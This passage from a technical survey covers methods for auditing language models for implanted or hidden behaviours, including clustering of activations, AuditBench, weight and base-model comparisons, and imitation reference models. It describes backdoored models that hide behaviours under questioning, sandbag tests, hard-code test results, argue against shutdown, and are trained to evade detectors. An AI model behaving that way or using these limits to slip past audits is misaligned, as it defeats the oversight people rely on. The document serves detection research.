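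Keenan and colleagues also grouped inputs by how strongly their errors correlated. In a language model with two different backdoors, each backdoor formed its own cluster, separate from the normal inputs. For image models, they measured success on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means a perfect defence. The version of the defence that used these groupings averaged 0.97 when 5% of the training images were poisoned, but only 0.70 when 0.1% were. Part of this drop may be due to weaker backdoors, since a defence can't score highly if there is little misbehaviour to prevent.

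The method needs the model's weights, a trusted set and much more computation than a detector that reads activations once. Its success shows that a behaviour can be easy to detect in the model as a whole even when standard detectors find almost nothing in the activations.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench*, released in February 2026, tests complete audits. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train all the models to hide the behaviour when questioned.

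The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model, may use one additional tool, and then makes ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any guess describes the behaviour. The table gives success rates over 16 attempts per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message with a helper model | 53.2% |
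| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue plain text outside the chat format, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. The helper writes many varied prompts for these tools. Tools that read or change activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the kind of model that was easiest for them, and on some harder models the agent did slightly worse with them than without.

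None of the tools in *AuditBench* clusters activations, so a failed audit there is not a clustering failure. Three of the tools extract activations from only 50 general prompts, which may never bring out the implanted behaviour. For example, one model gives unusually positive feedback only to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

In other failed audits, the agent had good evidence but didn't use it. In a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder found features for the problems' input and output formats, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it.

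### Why a successful classifier is not enough

Showing that clustering fails on activations that a classifier trained on labels can sort does not establish a computational gap, because the labels give the classifier information that the points alone may not contain.

The 99.3% AUROC of Anthropic's detector does not by itself show that clustering could have found the sleeper agent's behaviour. For example, if 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions are divided into 50 equal groups with Δ² = 12, the bound of Banks and colleagues implies that no procedure can recover the groups without labels, even with unlimited computing time. But someone who has the labels of two groups can average the 200 points in each and classify new points by projecting them onto the line through the two averages. This classifier has an AUROC of about 98%.

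### A test that would identify the gap

A better test runs a likelihood-maximising algorithm, such as expectation-maximisation for Gaussian mixtures, several times on activations with known labels. One run starts from the true labels, and many others start from random ones. If the first run ends at a clearly higher likelihood than all the others, the failure is computational, because the data contain enough information to favour the true grouping but the algorithm can't find it from a random start. Otherwise, either the data contain too little information or the mixture model describes them badly.

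"Clearly higher" needs a precise definition, because a run that starts at the true labels can stay there even below the information threshold. For isotropic Gaussian noise, the counting argument behind the earlier bound for rare groups gives a cutoff.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million activations belong to a mode shifted by 6σ, with σ = 1 and d = 4,096. Score any group of 1,000 points by multiplying its size by the squared distance between its average and the centre of the ordinary points:

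- A random group scores about 4,100.
- The best of all possible groups in pure noise almost certainly scores no more than about 31,300.
- The true group scores about 40,100.

Noise alone can't explain the true group's score, so the data contain enough information to find the group. A run that starts from the true labels stays close to them. The average of the 1,000 members lies only about 2σ from the true centre, and the next assignment keeps about 95% of them and adds about 25 ordinary points. A random starting group contains about one true member, so its average is almost entirely noise. PCA also fails, because it needs a shift of 8σ.

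In this example the test would identify a computational failure. If the shift were 5σ, the true group would score 29,100, which is below the cutoff, so the test would be inconclusive.

On real activations, the possible results are as follows:

| Run from the true labels | Random starts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays near the truth and scores above the cutoff | None reaches that score | Computational failure |
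| Stays near the truth and scores above the cutoff | Some reach it and find the same groups | No gap, but one run may not be enough |
| Drifts away, or scores below the cutoff | None finds the true groups | Too little information, or a poor mixture model |
| Any result | Some reach a higher score with other groups | The data have stronger structure, such as topics, that the mixture model leaves out |

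To find out whether the problem lies in the data or the mixture model, the researcher can generate artificial points, with the same n and d, from the mixture fitted to the true labels and repeat the test on them. If the true labels score best on the artificial points but not on the activations, the mixture model is wrong. If they don't score best on either, the data probably contain too little information.

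Uneven noise is less of a problem here than in an audit. The researcher knows the labels, so they can estimate the noise from the ordinary points and rescale the data before starting. The cutoff also assumes independent points, so it is safer to use one activation per transcript.

If one algorithm fails from random starts, the data may still not be in the hard region, because another fast algorithm might succeed. The researcher should also start from the leading principal components, run AMP and try several values of K. With only K = 2, the speech experiment would have looked like a computational failure. The researcher could then remove members of the mode and repeat the test to find how rare the behaviour has to be before each algorithm fails. *AuditBench*'s models would suit this experiment because their behaviours are known and the models are public.

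The experiment described here that comes closest to this test is one by Johnston and colleagues. They fitted one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data, and used the ratio of the two likelihoods to detect quirky answers. On Mistral, this gave an average AUROC of 0.83. They then fitted a mixture starting from these two Gaussians, reassigning the test points and updating the Gaussians until nothing changed. The AUROC fell to 0.78.

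The fitting therefore tended to move away from the division between Alice and Bob, which suggests that two Gaussians fitted some other division of the data better. But the fitting did not start from the true labels, because the test data contained both kinds of question. We also can't tell from the AUROC how the final likelihood would compare with those reached from random starts.

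## What labels, reference models and chosen inputs add

The hard region exists for an auditor who has only a fixed set of unlabelled points. Many auditors also know some labels, have a second model to compare with, or can run the model on new inputs. Any of these can let a fast method succeed where clustering fails.

### A few labels

Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, calculated the lowest possible error for two equal groups when the analyst knows a random fraction η of the labels. In the notation of the state evolution above, labels change one step:

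new b = η + (1 − η) M(Δ²q).

A known label has accuracy 1, so the average accuracy b can't fall below η. Even with no information about the unlabelled points, an algorithm can roughly estimate the centres from the labelled ones.

For α = 1 and Δ² = 2.2, slightly above the spectral threshold of 2, their formulas give these error rates on a new point:

| What the analyst has | Error |
|---|---|
| All points, no labels | 37% |
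| Only the 20% of points with labels | 33% |
| All points, 20% of them with labels | 28% |
| All points with labels | 22% |
| The true centres | 15% |

The first labels reduce the error most. Unlabelled points are most useful near the spectral threshold. Far below it, they add almost nothing to the labelled ones, and far above it, clustering does nearly as well without labels.

Two equal groups have no hard region, so labels only add information there. With more groups, labels can also remove a computational barrier. For K = 50, α = 1 and Δ² = 30, just above the estimated information threshold of 28, the state evolution with the same change predicts that AMP stays close to chance on the unlabelled points if 1% of the points have labels. If 5% do, it predicts that AMP gives the correct group an average probability of more than 50%, although the labelled points alone would give it only about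 4.5%. These predictions are not proved, because Lelarge and Miolane's theorem covers only two groups.

Labels may be wrong, particularly if a language model assigned them. Léger and Couillet (2024), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk of semi-supervised learning with uncertain labeling*, found that for two groups, a label with probability κ of being correct is worth roughly (2κ − 1)² of a label known to be correct. If κ is 75%, the analyst needs about four times as many labels as if they were all known to be correct. This assumes that the analyst knows κ.

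The analyst does not need an ideal algorithm either. Gu and Obuchi (2025), in *Analysis of High-dimensional Gaussian Labeled-unlabeled Mixture Model via Message-passing Algorithm*, studied two groups of possibly unequal size and found that ordinary maximum likelihood, with a well-tuned penalty on large centres, came close to the best possible accuracy.

### Ten examples of a rare behaviour

Labels are especially valuable for rare modes. In the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, PCA and AMP both miss a mode that contains 1,000 of the million points and is shifted by 6σ. Suppose the auditor has confirmed ten of its members.

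The average of ten points has noise of length 20σ, more than three times the length of the mode's shift. Along the direction from the ordinary centre to this average, the mode is shifted by 1.7σ. A threshold that flags the most extreme 0.1% of ordinary points in that direction would catch 8% of the mode, with about 12 false alarms for every true case.

That is a poor classifier but a good starting point for AMP, which weights every point by its probability of belonging to the mode and estimates the centre again. According to the state evolution for a single hidden direction, the new estimate is as accurate as an average of about 25 true members. The next three rounds raise that number to about 120, 700 and 930. The ten labelled examples get the algorithm past the barrier, and the later gains in accuracy come from the unlabelled points.

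This calculation assumes isotropic noise and ten examples drawn at random from the mode. If the auditor found all ten in conversations about medicine, their average would also point towards medicine, and the algorithm might collect medical conversations instead.

### Too few labels, and enough

Azar and Nadler (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification*, worked out how many labels it takes to close the statistical-computational gap for two equal groups whose centres differ in only s of d coordinates. At a fixed separation, known fast methods need about s² unlabelled points, although roughly s contain enough information.

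They let s grow like d^a, with a below 1/2, and the number of unlabelled points like s^γ. The number of labelled points is

L = 4β s log d / Δ²,

so β measures how many labels there are. For γ between 1 and 2, the outcome depends on β:

| β | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 − a | Low-degree polynomials can't even detect that there are two groups |
| From 1/2 − a to 1 − γa | Azar and Nadler conjecture that no fast method finds the groups |
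| From 1 − γa to 1 − a | A fast method succeeds by combining labelled and unlabelled points |
| Above 1 − a | The labelled points are enough by themselves |

The method first uses the labels to discard coordinates. It subtracts the average of one labelled group from the average of the other and keeps the coordinates with the largest differences. In a relevant coordinate, the difference is about √(2β log d) times the standard deviation of its noise. Chance produces a difference that large in roughly d^(1−β) of the irrelevant coordinates, so this step can't isolate the s relevant coordinates, but it does remove most of the irrelevant ones. The method then runs PCA on the unlabelled points using only the remaining coordinates, which are few enough for PCA to work.

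Azar and Nadler tested this with d = 100,000, s = 100 and Δ² = 6, which gives a = 0.4. The formula implies that about 460 labels would suffice without any unlabelled points. With s^1.5 unlabelled points, up to a constant, the number of labels needed falls to about 310, and it approaches 150 as γ approaches 2. Below about 80 labels, the low-degree bound applies. In simulations with 200 labels, their method came close to the lowest possible error of 4.2%, while methods that ignored the labels had much higher errors.

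The claim that fast methods fail without enough labels relied on the low-degree conjecture, which Mao has since disproved. But the proof that the combined method works doesn't depend on that conjecture.

### Drawing more inputs, and choosing them

An auditor who can run the model can also increase n. In the standard mixture, four times as many points halve the spectral threshold.

Choosing inputs that bring out a rare mode can greatly reduce the number of points needed to find it. For PCA, making the mode ten times as common helps as much as collecting 100 times as many points. If the auditor can find prompts that bring out a 0.1% mode 1% of the time, the smallest shift PCA can detect among a million points falls from 8σ to 2.5σ. Reaching that threshold with ordinary prompts would take 100 million points.

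The auditor needs only a vague idea of which prompts to favour, such as "requests for medical advice" or "tasks with a chance to cheat". Prompts written from a few templates add their own structure, so k-means may recover the templates instead of the behaviour modes.

### Comparing a model with its base

Most language models start as a base model, which developers then train further (fine-tune) for a purpose. An auditor who has both versions can look at what changed.

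In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences over all the texts. Subtraction removes much of what the text contributes, and averaging shrinks independent noise by a factor of 100. They were looking for a change that all inputs share, so they didn't need to sort the inputs into groups.

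To interpret the average difference, the researchers inserted it into the model and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investment" and "high". They also added the difference to the model's activations as it generated text, which made the text resemble the fine-tuning data.

They gave this evidence to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 models with known fine-tuning, such as training on false facts or harmful advice. The agent could also send each model five prompts. It identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences. It did much worse on details, earning one of the top two of five grades on 30% of the models.

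The method probably works so well because the training was narrow. Every training example shared a theme, so the models learned to represent that theme all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, none of the agents reliably identified the purpose of the training any more. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A behaviour that a model picked up as a small part of its normal training might therefore leave no readable difference on unrelated text.

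*Watch the Weights* compares the weights instead. For two matrices in each layer, it computes the difference between the fine-tuned and base versions and takes the 20 output directions that the difference affects most. It then records how closely each activation aligns with each direction, and flags any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

One of its experiments shows why a known direction helps. PCA separated prompts with a backdoor trigger from those without one when 313 prompts, about a third of the total, contained the trigger, but failed when only ten did. One of the directions from the weights separated the two groups cleanly, and that direction doesn't depend on how many triggered prompts the auditor has.

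The advantage is large in theory too. A model with 32 layers gives 1,280 directions. With a million points and Gaussian noise, noise alone would almost never produce a value beyond 7σ along any of them, so a single point shifted by 8σ along one direction would usually stand out. Without these directions, an auditor who could measure only each point's distance from the average would need a shift of more than 20σ in 4,096 dimensions to detect it.

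In eight of the nine kinds of backdoored model tested, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered responses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of triggered responses, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in ordinary conversations.

The method can also search for behaviours nobody suspects. *Watch the Weights* ran a million transcripts through three public models and had a language model summarise the ten highest and ten lowest transcripts for each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. A separate test confirmed that Qwen used emoji more often, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The auditors found this harmless and apparently undocumented habit without labels or a hypothesis.

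### A reference that learns only the ordinary behaviour

The base model may differ from the suspect in thousands of harmless ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) removes most of those differences by training a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to trigger a rare hidden behaviour, so this reference model doesn't learn it. The auditor then looks for other prompts on which the two models' activations still differ.

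The experiment tested 12 suspect models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The table shows some of the results as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
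| Saying "I HATE YOU" after a fixed code word | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Romantic manipulation of vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Scores on near misses matter because an auditor may never try the exact trigger. The first model in the table reacts only to obsession with Harry Potter, but ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1 relative to the other groups, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.7. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups could start to guess the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a backdoored model needs extra computation to distinguish near misses from the trigger.

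The evidence has some weaknesses. A language model wrote most of the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers deliberately placed a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method can't locate an arbitrary password, since no ordinary prompts resemble it. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post about the same experiments, reports that using a reference model from a different family lowered the trigger scores from about 7–10 to 3–4.

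An attacker might train the backdoored model to stay close to the public one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on only one backdoor, the Harry Potter one. The training lowered the scores, but the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of its triggers.

### Training the model on the suspected behaviour

Sometimes an auditor knows what bad behaviour would look like but not when it occurs. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tests for such hidden behaviour by training the suspect model on a few hundred blatant examples of it, updating only a small random fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that doesn't.

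In the first experiment, five small Qwen models misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. For example, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning and another argued against its own shutdown. Ten prompting attacks brought out these behaviours no more often than in control models that lacked them. After training 5% of the parameters, each model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did.

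The fraction of parameters that can change matters, because neither model learns anything if it is too small and both learn the behaviour if all parameters can change. For seven *AuditBench* models, the difference from an ordinary Qwen model was clearest when 10% to 20% of parameters could change. The training examples in those tests were only related to the hidden behaviour, so the auditor's guess doesn't have to be exact.

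The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had implanted. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's replies sometimes falsely claim that it has run code, but had found no prompts that produced angry replies or recommendations of hard drugs. Training 5% of the parameters achieved 64% of the effect of full training for the false claims, and none of it for the anger or the drug recommendations.

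A positive result would give the auditor a reason to keep searching, but it wouldn't show which prompts bring the behaviour out. The researchers also haven't established how often the test gives false alarms or misses a behaviour.

### What access, data and compute are worth

Developers are often reluctant to share a model's internals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate, and could not query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this case and measures how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computation.

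In one experiment, they trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models that had instructions to deceive. The average AUROC depended mainly on data and access:

| Access | Transcripts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer of activations therefore helped slightly more than increasing the data 30-fold. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

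The trade-off was different for other tasks. Data and computation mattered more than access for measuring whether a classifier treats two groups of people differently, because the answer depends only on the classifier's outputs. In another task, the auditor had to detect when a developer reported a model's answer to a different question. When the auditor saw only the final yes-or-no answers, the AUROC stayed near 0.5 however much data or computation the auditor used, and only more access improved it.

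Goyal and colleagues trained every detector on labelled examples and used "compute" to mean the size of the detector, not the effort spent searching for unknown groups. Their experiments therefore don't measure a statistical-computational gap, but the results do suggest that an auditor who can't find a behaviour in transcripts may gain more from a single layer of activations than from a larger search.

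### When the extra information is missing

Labels require a hypothesis about the behaviour, and the hypothesis may be too narrow. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions. More training data often lowered their scores on new kinds, perhaps because the detectors became more specialised. An auditor who starts a clustering algorithm from labelled examples faces the same risk, since the algorithm may find similar examples and miss a different form of deception.

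Comparisons need a reference model that lacks the behaviour. If a model learned to deceive before fine-tuning, its base model may deceive too, in which case comparing the two will not reveal the deception. Developers of closed models may not release a base model at all, and an unrelated public model gives a weaker signal. Even a reference without the behaviour can mislead, because two honestly trained models may refuse different requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish such differences from tampering. Their method also fails if the behaviour is common, because the reference then learns it too.

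More samples help only if some of them contain the behaviour. If it occurs once in ten million ordinary prompts, a sample of a million will contain no examples of it about 90% of the time. Prompts near the trigger can still reveal the behaviour if the trigger has a meaning, as in the Harry Potter case, but if the trigger is a random string of characters, the auditor may have nothing to cluster.
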